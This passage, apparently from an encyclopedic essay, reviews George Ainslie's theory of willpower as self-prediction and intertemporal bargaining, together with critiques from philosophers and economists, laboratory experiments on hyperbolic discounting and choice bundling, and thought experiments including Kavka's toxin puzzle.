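To illustrate with invented probabilities, suppose that q is 0.10 and the person starts with p at 0.78. She stakes 15.4 units and leans slightly towards resisting. She takes this as a sign that her rule is working and raises p to 0.85, which increases the stake to 17.0. If she starts with p at 0.74 instead, she stakes 14.5 units and leans towards giving in. She notices this and lowers p to 0.60, which reduces the stake to 11.4. A difference of four percentage points in her initial confidence leads to opposite choices between the same rewards. The feedback also strengthens her slight initial leaning, so a passing thought is less likely to reverse it.

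Every step here could have a sufficient cause, but an observer who knew only the rewards and their delays could not predict what she would do, and near the threshold she could not be sure herself. Further from the threshold, feedback makes her more predictable, because each success gives her more reason to expect the next one. Ainslie gives no formula for how much people revise their forecasts, so the size of the revisions in this illustration is arbitrary. For the same reason, the theory does not determine how close to the threshold a person must be before her choice becomes hard to predict.

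### Other explanations of willpower

Economists have often done without the concept of a will. Scott-Kakures notes that standard utility theory seems to have no use for one, since it assumes exponential discounting. Ainslie agrees that the will is not a separate organ. But people do struggle to keep resolutions, and if the standard theory were right, they would have nothing to struggle against.

The psychologist Roy Baumeister and his colleagues compared the will to a muscle that tires with use and grows stronger with exercise. In their experiments, people who had worked on an unattractive task gave up sooner on an unrelated one that also took self-control. Ainslie cites a 2006 finding by Mark Muraven, who had worked with Baumeister, that expecting a demanding task has the same effect as completing it, although expecting to use a muscle does not tire it. Researchers who repeated the original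 experiments with better safeguards against bias have since found a small effect or none, though they still disagree about methods. Ainslie suggests that if anything runs out, it is people's willingness to go on with the task.

Some economists built the same idea into their models. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer measure the cost of self-control by how far the value of the temptation exceeds that of the option the person chooses. Ainslie objects that this confuses the size of the challenge with the effort needed to meet it. Choices feel hardest when they are close, and a recovering alcoholic needs less effort the more confident she is that she won't drink.

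Bratman and Edward McClennen suggested that people exercise willpower by not reconsidering their plans. Richard Holton added that people can learn which thoughts lead to trouble and turn away from them early. Ainslie replies that people sometimes do reconsider, fully aware of the temptation, and still refuse it. They can even form a resolution on the spot, when they have no earlier plan to protect. McClennen later moved towards a bargaining model, adding that people feel some sympathy for their future selves.

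Ainslie's reply does not answer Bratman's later work. In *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower*, Bratman (2005) imagines a diner who limits herself to one glass because she wants to work afterwards. When someone offers her a second, she does reconsider, and finds that she values the second glass more than abstaining. Bratman gives two arguments that she could still be rational to refuse. The first is that people need stable plans to organise their lives, so an existing policy deserves some benefit of the doubt. Her present preference would normally override the policy, but she knows that she would regret drinking and be glad to have abstained. Because she identifies with her later self, this knowledge undermines the preference. The second argument is that lasting policies help to make her one person over time, so a policy has a better claim than a passing preference to represent what she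 herself wants.

Bratman asks what would be rational, whereas Ainslie asks what motivates her. People discount later regret as they discount anything else. In the numerical example, regret that came a day later would have to exceed 30 units to outweigh the 15 units she gains by giving in. Ainslie suggests that fear of regret may include the fear of losing one's ability to keep resolutions, which would make Bratman's explanation a version of Ainslie's. But someone might also dread regretting a single wasted evening, and if that is enough to stop her, she doesn't need to predict anything about later dinners.

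The psychologist Howard Rachlin holds that people resist temptation when they value a whole pattern of behaviour and don't want to spoil it, just as they wouldn't want to change single notes in a symphony. Ainslie agrees that patterns matter but asks what makes a pattern win out over a temptation. Listeners have no desire to hear a wrong note, but the pianist does want the wine. She could also value a pattern of sobriety that starts tomorrow, and drink tonight. On Ainslie's account, she rejects that compromise because drinking tonight would make her doubt that the pattern will ever start.

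The theory closest to Ainslie's is an economic model that Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole published in 2004. They accept that personal rules are self-enforcing contracts, but they replace the hyperbolic curve with Laibson's, which gives extra weight to immediate rewards. The people in their model remember what they did better than what they felt, so they have to draw conclusions about themselves from their past actions. Ainslie objects that Bénabou and Tirole attribute impulses to bodily arousal. People also put off dull tasks and buy houses against their better judgement, and buying a house can take longer than any arousal lasts.

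Still, Bénabou and Tirole give a definite reason why someone should learn from her own choice. Ainslie has more difficulty explaining why one lapse should greatly change a woman's forecast of her own choices when she has already watched herself make hundreds of similar ones. He could answer that she learns from an inexcusable lapse that her rule has stopped working, which she could not have learned from her earlier successes. He quotes the Victorian philosopher Alexander Bain, who thought that a single defeat undoes many victories.

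### Resolve and suppression

The pianist might also refuse the wine by keeping her mind off it. In his 2021 article, Ainslie calls this suppression, which includes both ignoring a temptation and inhibiting one's appetite for it. He distinguishes it from resolve, which depends on staking later rewards on the present choice. He compares the two to ways of saving an unpopular measure in a legislature. Resolve is like attaching the measure to a larger and more popular bill, because it ties tonight's abstinence to a whole series of good performances. Suppression is like declining to recognise the measure's opponents while holding the floor.

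People use suppression constantly in small ways. Someone who has decided to jump over a puddle ignores an itch and doesn't reconsider halfway across. But suppression, like any control of attention, is unreliable over long periods. Ainslie thinks suppression takes effort because letting one's thoughts wander is rewarding in itself, and a person on guard against temptation has to give that up.

Resolve takes little effort when a person is sure of it. Ainslie cites studies by Reuven Dar and colleagues of Orthodox Jews who never smoke on the Sabbath and flight attendants who never smoke on flights. Both groups had strong urges to smoke at other times but none at these. The flight attendants were obeying a rule that others enforce, so their case shows only that certainty can remove an urge. The Orthodox smokers come closer to what Ainslie means, because they maintain the prohibition themselves,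 although their community presumably expects it of them too. In a commentary on the article, Don Ross writes that he once had to struggle not to have a third glass of wine before bed but now stops at two without thinking about it.

Keeping a resolution takes effort when someone has a fairly good excuse to break it. She has to decide whether the excuse is good enough, and she risks finding out later that she was wrong. Ainslie uses this need for an excuse to separate good habits from mere routines. A woman who runs every evening can stay at home during a storm and run the next day as usual. If she stays at home because she doesn't feel like running, she will find it harder to start again. Her route to work is only a routine, so she can change it whenever she likes without an excuse.

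Brain imaging may offer a way to test the distinction. When people resist temptation, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area towards the front of the brain, becomes more active. Ainslie links this activity to suppression. In a 2013 experiment by Molly Crockett and colleagues, men could commit themselves in advance to waiting for a more attractive erotic picture. The area was less active when they had committed themselves than when they had to keep waiting with both options open. If Ainslie is right, a personal rule should also reduce the activity, but when he wrote, the experiment to test this had only been proposed.

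Researchers at Indiana University replied that self-prediction is only one of many ways to strengthen a long-term motive. A student who goes to the library, for example, makes studying more attractive and video games less so. Ainslie does not count that as willpower, because the student acts before the temptation arrives. But the researchers have a point if someone can strengthen her motive during a temptation without predicting her later choices, as the pianist might by vividly imagining tonight's audience.

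### Does one choice cause the next?

Bratman doubts that today's choice causes later ones rather than just indicating them. Suppose the pianist has a weakness for wine that will lead her to drink on most nights. Drinking tonight would be a sign of bad performances to come, but abstaining tonight would not cure the weakness. She would be giving up a glass of wine for a misleading sign that she will perform well.

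In Ainslie's account, one choice does affect the next, because the pianist will remember it. If she abstains tonight, she will have more confidence in herself tomorrow, and so more to lose by drinking then. Her belief that tonight matters can therefore be self-fulfilling, as can the opposite belief. If she is convinced that one evening has no effect on another, she has no confidence to protect and will treat each glass as an isolated pleasure.

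This reply has a limit. Suppose that in the numerical example p − q is 0.70, but 0.20 of it only reflects what today's choice indicates about a weakness the person already has. Resisting would cause the remaining 0.50, which is worth 11.4 units, less than the 15 lost by resisting. Someone who counted only the 0.50 would take the smaller reward, while someone who counted the whole 0.70 would resist. Ainslie is describing what motivates people, so he can accept that they don't distinguish the two parts. But then some successful self-control would depend on a mistake about what a choice can achieve. Philosophers debate whether this is a mistake when they discuss Newcomb's problem, a thought experiment about choosing when someone has already predicted the choice.

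### Is anyone bargaining?

A commentary called *The will* (2005) accepts that a commitment gets part of its force from what present action predicts about future action, but rejects the idea that interests or momentary selves compete as bargaining parties. The threshold calculation gives some support to this view, because it uses one person's forecasts and would give the same result without any mention of a second self.

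Ainslie's comparison with bargaining adds a conflict between present and later preferences, which prediction alone leaves out. Ainslie has a habit of putting the work he needs to take to the office near his front door the day before. He might do this just to find it easily, or he might do it to stop himself from putting the work off. In the first case, he can readily switch to a more convenient method. In the second, he will feel uneasy about switching, because the convenience might be an excuse to procrastinate. He can predict his own behaviour in both cases, but he has reason to distrust what he will want later only in the second.

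In another commentary on the 2021 article, the philosophers Stephen Setman and Daniel Kelly suggest why the social comparison seems so natural. People may have first developed the ability to track reputations and enforce commitments in their dealings with one another, then applied it to themselves. Setman and Kelly present this history only as a possibility.

Rachlin's criticism applies to self-prediction as well as bargaining. In *Problems with internalization* (2005), he credits *Breakdown of Will* with important insights into self-control. But he argues that the theory becomes less testable as Ainslie takes concepts whose meaning lies in overt behaviour and its consequences and moves them inside the person. Observers can see whether the pianist drinks, how often, and what happens afterwards, but not whether she is treating tonight as a test case.

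Ainslie acknowledges that some behavioural psychologists regard dividing a person into successive parts as heresy. He replies that without this step they cannot explain what enforces a resolution. He also admits that the best argument for his model at present may be that it is simpler than the alternatives. That is a weak defence against Rachlin, because nobody observes p or q, so a theorist could choose values afterwards to fit whatever a person does. To test the theory, researchers need to measure or change people's forecasts before they choose. For instance, they could tell some participants that today's choice is the best indication of how they will choose in future, then see whether those participants become more patient.

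## Laboratory experiments on delay and on choosing in series

To test Ainslie's theory, experimenters can easily offer a pigeon or a student two rewards at different delays, or let one choice determine several rewards. It is much harder to test his claim that people resist temptation because of what they expect themselves to do in the future, and few experimenters have tried.

### Do preferences reverse as rewards get closer?

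In 1972 Howard Rachlin and Leonard Green offered pigeons a small amount of food at once or a larger amount four seconds later. The birds took the small amount. Rachlin and Green then added an earlier choice between two keys. Pecking one key led, after a wait, to the same two options, while pecking the other led, after the same wait, to the larger reward only. When the wait was short, the birds kept both options and then took the small reward, but when it was long, they chose the key that led only to the larger one. Ainslie's own pigeons likewise acted against a preference they were about to have when they pecked a key to cancel an early reward.

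Ainslie and Monterosso cite similar results with people. In a 1980 experiment by Jay Solnick and colleagues, participants could stop an irritating noise for a short time soon or for a longer time later. Most switched to the longer break when the experimenters delayed both breaks further. Adolescents with intellectual disabilities made the same switch with food in 1988. Kris Kirby and Richard Herrnstein reported in 1995 that more than 90 per cent of participants switched from a smaller, earlier sum of money to a larger, later one as the delay to both increased.

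Most experiments on people now use money, often imaginary money, because participants don't have to wait in the laboratory to receive it. A typical question asks whether someone would prefer $10 tomorrow or $15 in 25 days. Wang and Monterosso (2025), in *Framing as a mechanism to overcome the temptation of bad habits*, report that a person's answers are fairly stable for at least a year. Yet people discount less if the experimenter gives the date of a payment instead of the number of days until it arrives. If value depended only on amount and delay, the wording would make no difference. A person's k therefore describes how she chooses in a particular setting, and may not carry over to others.

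The questions are also much more precise than ordinary temptations. Wang and Monterosso give the example of an afternoon snack, which may spoil dinner, add a little weight and start a habit. Nobody could say exactly how large any of those consequences would be or when it would occur.

### Is the human curve an artefact?

The economists Harrison and Lau (2005), in *Is the evidence for hyperbolic discounting in humans just an experimental artefact?*, argue that the experiments on people have a basic flaw. A participant who chooses money today gets it immediately, but if she chooses money next month, she has to trust the experimenter to pay and may have to go to some trouble to collect it. She may want a premium for this, however short the delay. Her answers will then look like those of someone who discounts steeply at first and gently afterwards, even if she discounts exponentially.

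Their remedy is a front-end delay, where the earlier payment also arrives after a wait. The participant then has the same doubts about both payments, so her doubts no longer affect her choice. Harrison and Lau cite a 1999 experiment by Maribeth Coller and Melonie Williams in which people's discount rates were 28 percentage points higher on average without a 30-day front-end delay than with one. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 3 to 52 points. Harrison and colleagues used a front-end delay in a large field experiment in Denmark and found that discount rates hardly varied with the time horizon.

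The front-end delay would hide the step in Laibson's curve, which affects only immediate rewards, and Harrison and Lau accept that their design cannot distinguish that curve from an exponential one. But Mazur's hyperbola goes on flattening after the first month. If a woman's k is 0.003 per day and the earlier payment is 30 days away, she should want interest of about 126 per cent a year to wait 180 days longer, but only about 74 per cent a year to wait 720 days longer. The difference would be smaller for someone more patient, but the Danish result still counts against using Mazur's formula to describe how those adults made choices about money.

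Ainslie and Monterosso had already made an exception for financial planning, where they say people do not seem to discount hyperbolically. The exception is reasonable, because someone who can save or borrow can compare any offer with the going rate of interest, and her choice is then poor evidence of how much she minds waiting. But choices about money are then also poor evidence of impatience when they look hyperbolic, and many of the experiments that support hyperbolic discounting used money.

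Asking about several delays on the same day also doesn't show whether people change their minds as time passes. The people in Ainslie's audiences who chose $100 now, but would wait for $200 when both sums were years away, had not yet changed theirs. To see whether they did, researchers would have to ask them again when the smaller sum was nearly due, or run a similar test over weeks. Harrison and Lau report that a large field study which returned to the same people found their choices about money consistent over time.

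Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger (2015) compared choices about money with choices about tedious work. Participants divided tasks between dates, first in advance and again when some of the work was due immediately. The second time, they put off more of the immediate work than they had planned. Their choices about money were nearly consistent. Participants who put off work were also more likely to want to commit themselves in advance. These results suggest that Harrison and Lau were largely right about money, while Ainslie was right about the unpleasant tasks and immediate pleasures that concern him most.

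### Delay or risk?

The objection about trust doesn't apply to the experiments with animals, since a pigeon doesn't judge whether the experimenter is honest, but a pigeon may still treat a delayed meal as an uncertain one. Ross (2021), in *Is resolve mainly about resisting hyperbolic discounting?*, gives the example of a bee that has found some food where she can see no wasp. There may be more food over the hill, but also a wasp. If she stays, she looks impatient, though she may only be cautious. Ross points out that wild animals seldom choose between rewards that differ only in their timing. He also doubts that experimenters can fully convince animals in a laboratory that the danger is gone. For example, a mouse in a cage with no predators still keeps close to the wall.

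Risk can even produce Mazur's formula exactly. Suppose that some mishap might cancel a delayed reward, with a constant chance λ per day. The chance that the reward survives a delay D is then e^(−λD), which is exponential discounting. But an animal might not know λ. Peter Sozou showed in 1998 that if its guesses about λ follow an exponential distribution with mean k, the average chance of survival is

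1 / (1 + kD)

This is Mazur's formula for a reward of one unit, so we cannot tell from the curve's shape whether animals dislike delay itself or the risk that comes with it.

The two explanations do differ about what happens during the wait. In the earlier choice between 40 units and 100 units three days later, with k at 1 per day, the larger reward is worth almost twice as much as the smaller one ten days before the smaller one is due. If those ten days pass without a mishap, the animal has reason to think that the danger is lower than it feared, and the calculation reduces its k to 1/11. It now values the larger reward at 78.6 and the smaller at 40, which is the same ratio as before, so an animal that learned in this way would never change its mind.

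Rachlin and Green's pigeons did change their preference, although nothing had gone wrong during the wait. Risk alone can explain this only if the birds failed to learn from all their earlier safe waits. That may be true of pigeons, but it is less convincing for the people who agreed to do a dull task next week and put it off when next week came. Researchers can separate risk from delay more directly by measuring attitudes to both in the same people, as Harrison, Hofmeyr and colleagues did with student smokers and non-smokers in Cape Town (*Risk Preferences, Time Preferences, and Smoking Behavior*).

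### Making one choice settle several

Hyperbolic discounting implies that people will be more patient when they choose for a whole series at once. Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello tested this in 2001 by offering students a smaller reward soon or a larger one later, using money in one experiment and pizza in another. In one condition the students chose again each week for five weeks, and in another their choice in the first week applied to all five. They chose the larger, later rewards more often when they made a single choice for all five weeks.

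Ainslie and Monterosso repeated the experiment in 2003 with eight rats. They measured how much immediate sugar water a rat valued as much as 150 microlitres delivered after three seconds. In one condition the rat chose on every trial, and in the other each choice also fixed what it would get on the next two trials. All eight rats tolerated delay better when one choice covered three trials.

It matters that rats do this because a student might do it for other reasons. She may have been taught to act on principle, want to look sensible, or guess what the experimenter hopes to find. None of these reasons applies to rats, so their behaviour suggests that the values of later rewards add up as Ainslie's theory requires, without any help from culture. The rat experiments also help with a problem in the earlier human experiments, in which bundling made the total reward larger. People discount large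 sums less steeply than small ones, so the students might have become more patient because the total was larger. Researchers have rarely found this size effect in other animals.

Stein and Madden (2021), in *Choice bundling, unpacked*, dealt with the problem in people by keeping the totals constant. They asked 252 American adults online to choose between $500 now and $1,000 later, and adjusted the delay until each person was about equally happy with either. They then split both sums into three instalments, and into nine. The instalments were as far apart as the delay to the first of the larger payments. (The money was imaginary, and the researchers left out 30 people who had failed checks on their attention.)

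| Number of payments | Average delay that participants accepted | Delay predicted by hyperbolic discounting | Delay predicted by exponential discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 266 days | 266 days | 266 days |
| 3 | 443 days | 407 days | 266 days |
| 9 | 715 days | 653 days | 266 days |

The predictions start from the average delay for a single payment. Splitting the payments makes no difference to an exponential discounter. The participants instead accepted a longer delay for each instalment, on average about a tenth longer than Mazur's hyperbolic formula predicts. Individuals varied so much that Stein and Madden could neither distinguish this gap from zero nor show that it was negligible. Laibson's curve also predicts longer delays, so the experiment counts against exponential discounting more clearly than it supports Mazur's formula in particular. Another limitation is that someone who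 was already very patient could be asked about payments more than two centuries away.

The method also works for losses. Stein, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Choice Bundling Increases Valuation of Delayed Losses More Than Gains*, studied 302 American smokers who smoked at least ten cigarettes a day. Half chose between imaginary gains and half between imaginary losses, again singly or in bundles of three or nine. Bundling made delayed money count for more in both groups, and more so for losses. There was no clear difference between bundles of three and nine. If the same is true of health, adding up the harm from continuing might help smokers more than adding up the benefits of stopping, but the researchers did not test that.

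These experiments all support the claim that bundling choices into a series favors larger, later rewards, but they don't test self-prediction, because participants had no later choices to predict once they had chosen.

### Telling people that today's choice predicts the next

In a third condition, closer to everyday self-control, Kirby and Guastello left the students free to choose each week but suggested at the start that their first choice might be a good sign of their later choices. More of the students then chose the larger-later reward, though not as many as when the first choice was binding. According to Stein and Madden, the effect was statistically significant for food but not for money.

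Hofmeyr, Ainslie and colleagues (2011), in *The relationship between addiction and reward bundling*, used the same three conditions with 30 smokers and 30 non-smokers at the University of Cape Town. The students each made four choices, two weeks apart, and received the money they chose. The experimenters told one group that what people choose one week is "often what they go on choosing in later weeks", while stressing that they were free to choose differently. Smokers, but not non-smokers, became more patient when they heard this or when their first choice was binding, and the effect grew as they made more choices.

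The researchers expected non-smokers to benefit less because they thought non-smokers already saw their choices as a series. That is possible, but non-smokers would also have had little room to improve if they already chose mostly the larger rewards. If the groups were equal in size, only ten smokers heard the suggestion. The systematic review *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting* found only four experiments on bundling of any kind, three of which reported a benefit.

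Just knowing that more choices are coming can have the opposite effect. Khan and Dhar (2007), in *Where There Is a Way, Is There a Will?*, offered 132 business students 100 rupees immediately or 175 rupees two weeks later. The immediate money was chosen by 37.1 per cent when they thought this was their only choice, and by 64.5 per cent when they knew they would have the same choice a month later. The increase came from students who scored high on a test of self-control, among whom the figure rose from 21.3 to 64.4 per cent. When the choice was between films, the share who picked an undemanding film over a worthwhile one rose from 57.5 to 80 per cent.

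Khan and Dhar explain this by optimism. People who expect to be good next time feel less guilty about indulging now. In a related experiment, 67 per cent of women predicted that they would choose a serious magazine such as *The Economist* the following week, but only 36 per cent of a comparable group did so when the week came. The experiments are compatible with Ainslie's theory. He says that people give up such plans once they stop trusting them, and the participants had no record of broken resolutions about magazines to make them suspicious. But the experiments do show that having a series of choices ahead is not enough to make people bundle them.

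Khan and Dhar then tried the suggestion with a choice between a large cookie and a plain fat-free yoghurt. Of the participants who knew that they would choose again the following week, 90 per cent took the cookie. When the experimenters also told them that today's choice was the best indicator of next week's, because they would be in the same situation, the share fell to 53 per cent.

A third group, who thought they were choosing only once, took the cookie 46.6 per cent of the time. So the suggestion only brought people back to roughly where they would have been if they had never heard about next week. It seems to have removed an excuse without adding a reason to resist. This may be because the series was short. In the earlier numerical example, resisting left a person 15 units worse off, and adding a second week to the bundle made up only about 4 of them. Kirby and Guastello, and Hofmeyr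 and colleagues, used longer series, but they compared the suggestion with a series of free choices, so their results could also come from removing an excuse.

In another experiment with the same snacks, Khan and Dhar told some of their 160 participants in advance what they would get the following week.

| What participants expected next week | Share who took the cookie today |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.5% |
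| The same choice again | 70% |
| A yoghurt | 90% |
| A cookie | 42.5% |

If people resist to protect their expectations, fixing next week's snack should make today's cookie more tempting, whichever snack it is, because resisting no longer protects anything. The yoghurt result fits this prediction, but the cookie result contradicts it. Guilt accounts for both, since a yoghurt next week makes up for a cookie today and another cookie doesn't. Ainslie could answer that participants learned nothing about their own self-control from a snack the experimenters had fixed, and that refusing one cookie in a laboratory hardly involves a personal rule. But if that is right, the fall from 90 to 53 per cent is not good evidence for personal rules either.

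The suggestion could work for other reasons. Participants may take it as a hint that the experimenter approves of patience, or may want to appear consistent. It may also draw their attention to the later rewards. Wang and Monterosso describe experiments in which people discounted less after thinking about why they do things instead of how, with no mention of their future choices. To rule out these explanations, researchers would have to know whether the suggestion changed what participants expected of themselves, and whether those whose expectations changed most also became the most patient.

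No one knows whether the suggestion also helps people resist a real temptation. In 2022, Stein and colleagues knew of no clinical test of it. In 2025, Wang and Monterosso suggested that it could help people break bad habits. They pointed to the experiment with smokers in Cape Town and to 12-step programmes such as Alcoholics Anonymous, which teach members that one drink is never just one and which do comparatively well at keeping people abstinent. But these programmes also offer meetings and mutual support, so their success does not show how much this teaching contributes.

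### Why the whole process is hard to test

Ainslie (2013), in *Intertemporal Bargaining in Addiction*, calls these results suggestive and says that processes with feedback are "notoriously hard to experiment on", even in physics. He and Monterosso had earlier written that controlled experiments on this feedback process were probably impossible. An experimenter normally changes one thing and measures its effect on another, but here the person's forecast and choice affect each other, and both can change several times before the person does anything observable.

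Ainslie's theory also implies that taking part in an experiment gives people a good excuse for breaking their own rules. A dieter can eat an experimenter's cookie without concluding that her diet has failed, because she does not expect psychologists to offer her cookies every day. The more unusual the laboratory is, the less she can infer from her choice there about her choices at home. Bringing people into a laboratory may therefore remove the effect that experimenters want to study. This would explain weak results, but it would also make the theory hard to refute with such results, because it predicts them.

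One way around the problem is to study a similar situation between two people. Wang and Monterosso describe a 2002 experiment in which Monterosso and colleagues had pairs play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. When two players were cooperating, the experimenters falsely told them once that the other had defected. Cooperation fell and took many rounds to recover. When both players were defecting, a single false report of cooperation had no effect beyond the next round. This resembles Ainslie's claim that one lapse destroys more trust than one success creates. But the players were deceived about what someone else had done, whereas a person who has just broken her own rule knows that she did it.

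Ainslie hoped for better evidence from brain imaging. In one experiment by Shan Luo and colleagues, participants choosing between a smaller, sooner reward and a larger, later one were indifferent. When the researchers offered the same rewards one at a time, the later reward produced less activity in the brain's reward centres than the sooner one. Ainslie infers that having to choose adds some motive for waiting. That motive could be self-prediction, but participants might equally pay more attention to the size of a reward when they can compare it with another. Ainslie says such studies are far from definitive.

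In *Increasing resolution in the mechanisms of resolve*, Bulley and Schacter (2021) think the difficulty lies partly in the theory. Ainslie allows self-prediction to be an explicit bargain, a vague awareness or something people do not represent to themselves at all. If careful interviews found that people refused chocolate simply because they thought even one piece would do a little harm, without considering what they would eat tomorrow, Ainslie could still say that they were predicting their own behaviour without knowing it. Bulley and Schacter conclude that the theory is "resistant to disconfirmation".

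Their criticism applies to self-prediction, the part of the theory that Ainslie's account of free will depends on. It does not apply to his account of bundling, which the results of Stein and Madden's experiment would have contradicted if participants had accepted the same delay for one payment as for nine.

Bulley and Schacter suggest how Ainslie could make his theory more definite. If people predict their own behaviour by imagining future temptations, they should need the memories they use to build such scenes, and resolving to do something should activate the same brain network as remembering past failures. People with damage to the hippocampus, who have trouble imagining the future, should then find it harder to start keeping a resolution, but perhaps not to continue an existing good habit. If people only need to know that giving in once makes them more likely to give in again, without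 imagining it, these patients might do as well as anyone else. Ainslie has suggested both possibilities, so he would have to choose one before seeing the results.

### What a decisive experiment would measure

A convincing test would need people who face a temptation that matters to them outside the laboratory, such as smokers who have just quit. Every day, researchers could ask them how likely they are to stay off cigarettes for the next month if they hold out today, and how likely if they smoke. The answers are p and q from the earlier calculation. Ainslie's theory predicts that people will hold out when the gap between p and q is wide, not simply when they feel confident.

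The researchers would then have to change the gap for some smokers and not for others. They could give one group accurate figures on how often a single cigarette leads to a full relapse, a second group equally vivid information about the health benefits of quitting, and a third group encouragement that raised p and q by the same amount. If self-prediction is what keeps people from smoking, the first group should hold out best, and those whose gap widened most should improve most. The first group should also do worse than the others after a lapse, since they would have lost more confidence. Reminders about health and a wish to please the experimenter would not obviously produce both effects. The experiment also raises an ethical problem, because the researchers would expect the treatment to harm some of the people it failed to help.

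To test for feedback, the researchers could ask for the forecasts twice within a few minutes, giving no new information in between. Smokers whose gap was just wide enough to make them hold out should become more confident, and those just below that point less confident. The questions themselves might make people treat today as a test case, so the researchers would need another group that they questioned only at the end.

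The theory would look doubtful if the figures changed people's forecasts but not their smoking, or if all three groups did equally well. Ainslie could still reply that the smokers could not report their real forecasts, but he would have to say in advance how else to detect them.

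## Thought experiments about intention

Ainslie had already interviewed people who were trying to break a bad habit, and their answers disappointed him. *Can Thought Experiments Prove Anything About the Will?* (Ainslie, 2007) reports that when he asked whether a lapse today would make it harder to resist tomorrow, they were almost as likely to say no as yes. He concludes that people notice little about their own willpower. A critic could conclude instead that many people don't stake their future self-control on today's choice.

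He had also tried acting out the bargaining with lecture audiences. He goes along the rows, and each person says either "cooperate", which earns everyone in the room a dime, or "defect", which earns that person alone a dollar. He stops at an unpredictable point after at least twenty turns. An early player cares what later players do, much as a person cares what her later selves do, but she can influence them only by example. If everyone follows her in cooperating, she makes at least two dollars, so she may come out ahead by giving up the certain dollar. Players often said afterwards that the social situation had affected their choices, and Ainslie thinks social feelings tend to outweigh the money. He turned to thought experiments hoping to reach what people know about the will but cannot report when asked.

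### What a thought experiment can rule out

The physicist Ernst Mach believed that thought experiments draw on experience that people have never put into words. Leibniz, for example, used one to test Descartes's claim that a light ball striking a heavier one bounces back at the same speed, while a heavy ball striking a lighter one moves on together with it. Leibniz imagined making the striking ball gradually heavier. At some point, a tiny increase in weight would turn a rebound into forward motion, and nobody had ever seen such a sudden change.

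The method also works in psychology. Barbara Abbott answered the claim that people think in the language they speak by asking why, if so, it is so hard to put thoughts into English. The familiar experience of struggling to find words is enough to refute the claim, though it doesn't show what people think in instead.

Ainslie wants to refute the assumption that the will affects a person's choices but her choices do not affect her will. If that were true, she would learn nothing from backing out of something difficult today that could change her ability to will difficult things tomorrow. Daniel Dennett has criticised many philosophical thought experiments as "intuition pumps", which persuade readers by leaving out the complexity of real minds, so Ainslie sets himself some rules. The imaginary case should stay close to ordinary life, the hypothesis should be specific, and the experimenter should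 keep what people report separate from his explanation of it.

His simplest case, which he owes to John Monterosso, shows how hard the last rule is to follow. A smoker who is trying to quit craves a cigarette. An angel tells her that she will smoke a pack a day from tomorrow, whatever she does now. Lecture audiences agree that she has no incentive to refuse the cigarette. They say the same if the angel tells her that she will never smoke again after today. Ainslie infers that refusing matters only as a precedent. But smoking now might also make it harder to abstain tomorrow by renewing her dependence on nicotine, and the angel's assurance removes that effect too. The audiences' answers suggest that people refuse a cigarette mainly because of its effect on later smoking, but they don't show how that effect comes about.

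### Kavka's toxin problem

Ainslie's next case comes from the philosopher Gregory Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983), in which an eccentric billionaire offers someone a vial of toxin that would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay her a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon. A reliable brain scanner will check whether she has the intention. She doesn't have to drink the toxin to be paid, and she is free to change her mind once she has the money.

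She first thinks of forming the intention to drink the toxin, collecting the money and then not drinking. But someone who plans to change her mind doesn't intend to drink. She would gladly suffer a day's illness for a million dollars, so she considers drinking it. Then she remembers that by the afternoon she will either have the money or not, and drinking will not change that. Whatever she plans, she can foresee that she will have no reason to drink and a good reason not to.

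The contract forbids the obvious workarounds. She may not set up a penalty for failing to drink, such as having to give everything she owns to a political party she dislikes. She also may not hire a hypnotist or arrange to forget the important facts. As midnight approaches, she grits her teeth and mutters that she will drink it.

Kavka concludes that intentions are dispositions to act, based on reasons for acting, and not commands that people can give themselves whenever they like. The million dollars is a reason only to have the intention. He argues that reasons for acting constrain what people can intend, just as evidence constrains what they can believe.

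### The frightened actor

Ainslie retells the problem without the brain scanner. A mediocre film actor gets his big break playing a timid man who is sent down a terrifying toboggan run. A stunt man can do the run, but the actor must first play a scene in which he is terrified. He can't fake the fear, and the director will fire him if he is unconvincing. Since the run does terrify him, he signs up to do it himself. He can still back out after the scene, but if he expects to, he won't be frightened during the scene.

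Audiences are uncomfortable with both cases. Most people say at first that the woman has no incentive to drink the toxin once she has the money, then struggle to explain how she could have intended to drink it. In the actor's case, someone occasionally suggests that the director may want to reshoot the scene, and that an actor who had backed out once could hardly believe in his own intention the second time. Ainslie calls this a partial solution, because the actor might know there will be no reshoot.

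His full solution applies the same idea to the rest of the actor's life. The actor needs to pledge something that he can't take back, and all he has is the credibility of his later intentions. If he backs out, he will find it harder to believe himself the next time he resolves to face something frightening. This gives him a reason to do the run even after the filming, and because he can foresee that reason, he can sincerely intend beforehand to do the run. As with a personal rule, the more he expects to keep the pledge, the more he has to lose by breaking it.

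The woman with the toxin could reason in the same way. Suppose, with invented figures, that she would pay $1,000 to avoid the illness, and that being sure of keeping her difficult intentions in future is worth $20,000 to her. She should drink if backing out would reduce her chance of keeping them by more than five percentage points. She can ignore the million dollars, because by then nothing she does can affect it. If she thinks backing out would weaken only her intentions to drink toxins for billionaires, she has almost nothing at stake. Ainslie says much the same of the actor, who will probably have to stake his confidence in facing fears of all kinds.

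### Has Ainslie solved the problem or changed it?

Kavka had considered something like this solution. He says that promising herself to drink the toxin could help the woman if she were one of those "strange people" who take pride in never releasing themselves from such promises, but he stipulates that she isn't. He and Ainslie agree that a stake in her own reliability could let her form the intention, but they disagree about how unusual such a stake is.

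Mele (1992), in *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs*, adds an explicit condition. To win the money, the woman must be convinced at midnight that she will have no reason to drink. If she expects to drink to protect her credibility, she fails the condition, so Ainslie has not solved this version of the problem. Ainslie can fairly reply that he is trying to explain real people, few of whom could meet the condition because they learn about themselves from what they do.

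His inference from the audiences' discomfort is a more serious weakness. Their difficulty suggests that people can't intend to do what they expect not to do. Several philosophers accept some limit of this kind, and it doesn't imply that a person's choices affect her will. Mele imagines a man called Ted, who knows that an evil genius will ensure he drinks any non-lethal toxin left near him. Since Ted will drink it anyway, he decides he might as well intend to and collect the million. If Ted can form this intention, it is because he expects to drink the toxin, not because of his credibility.

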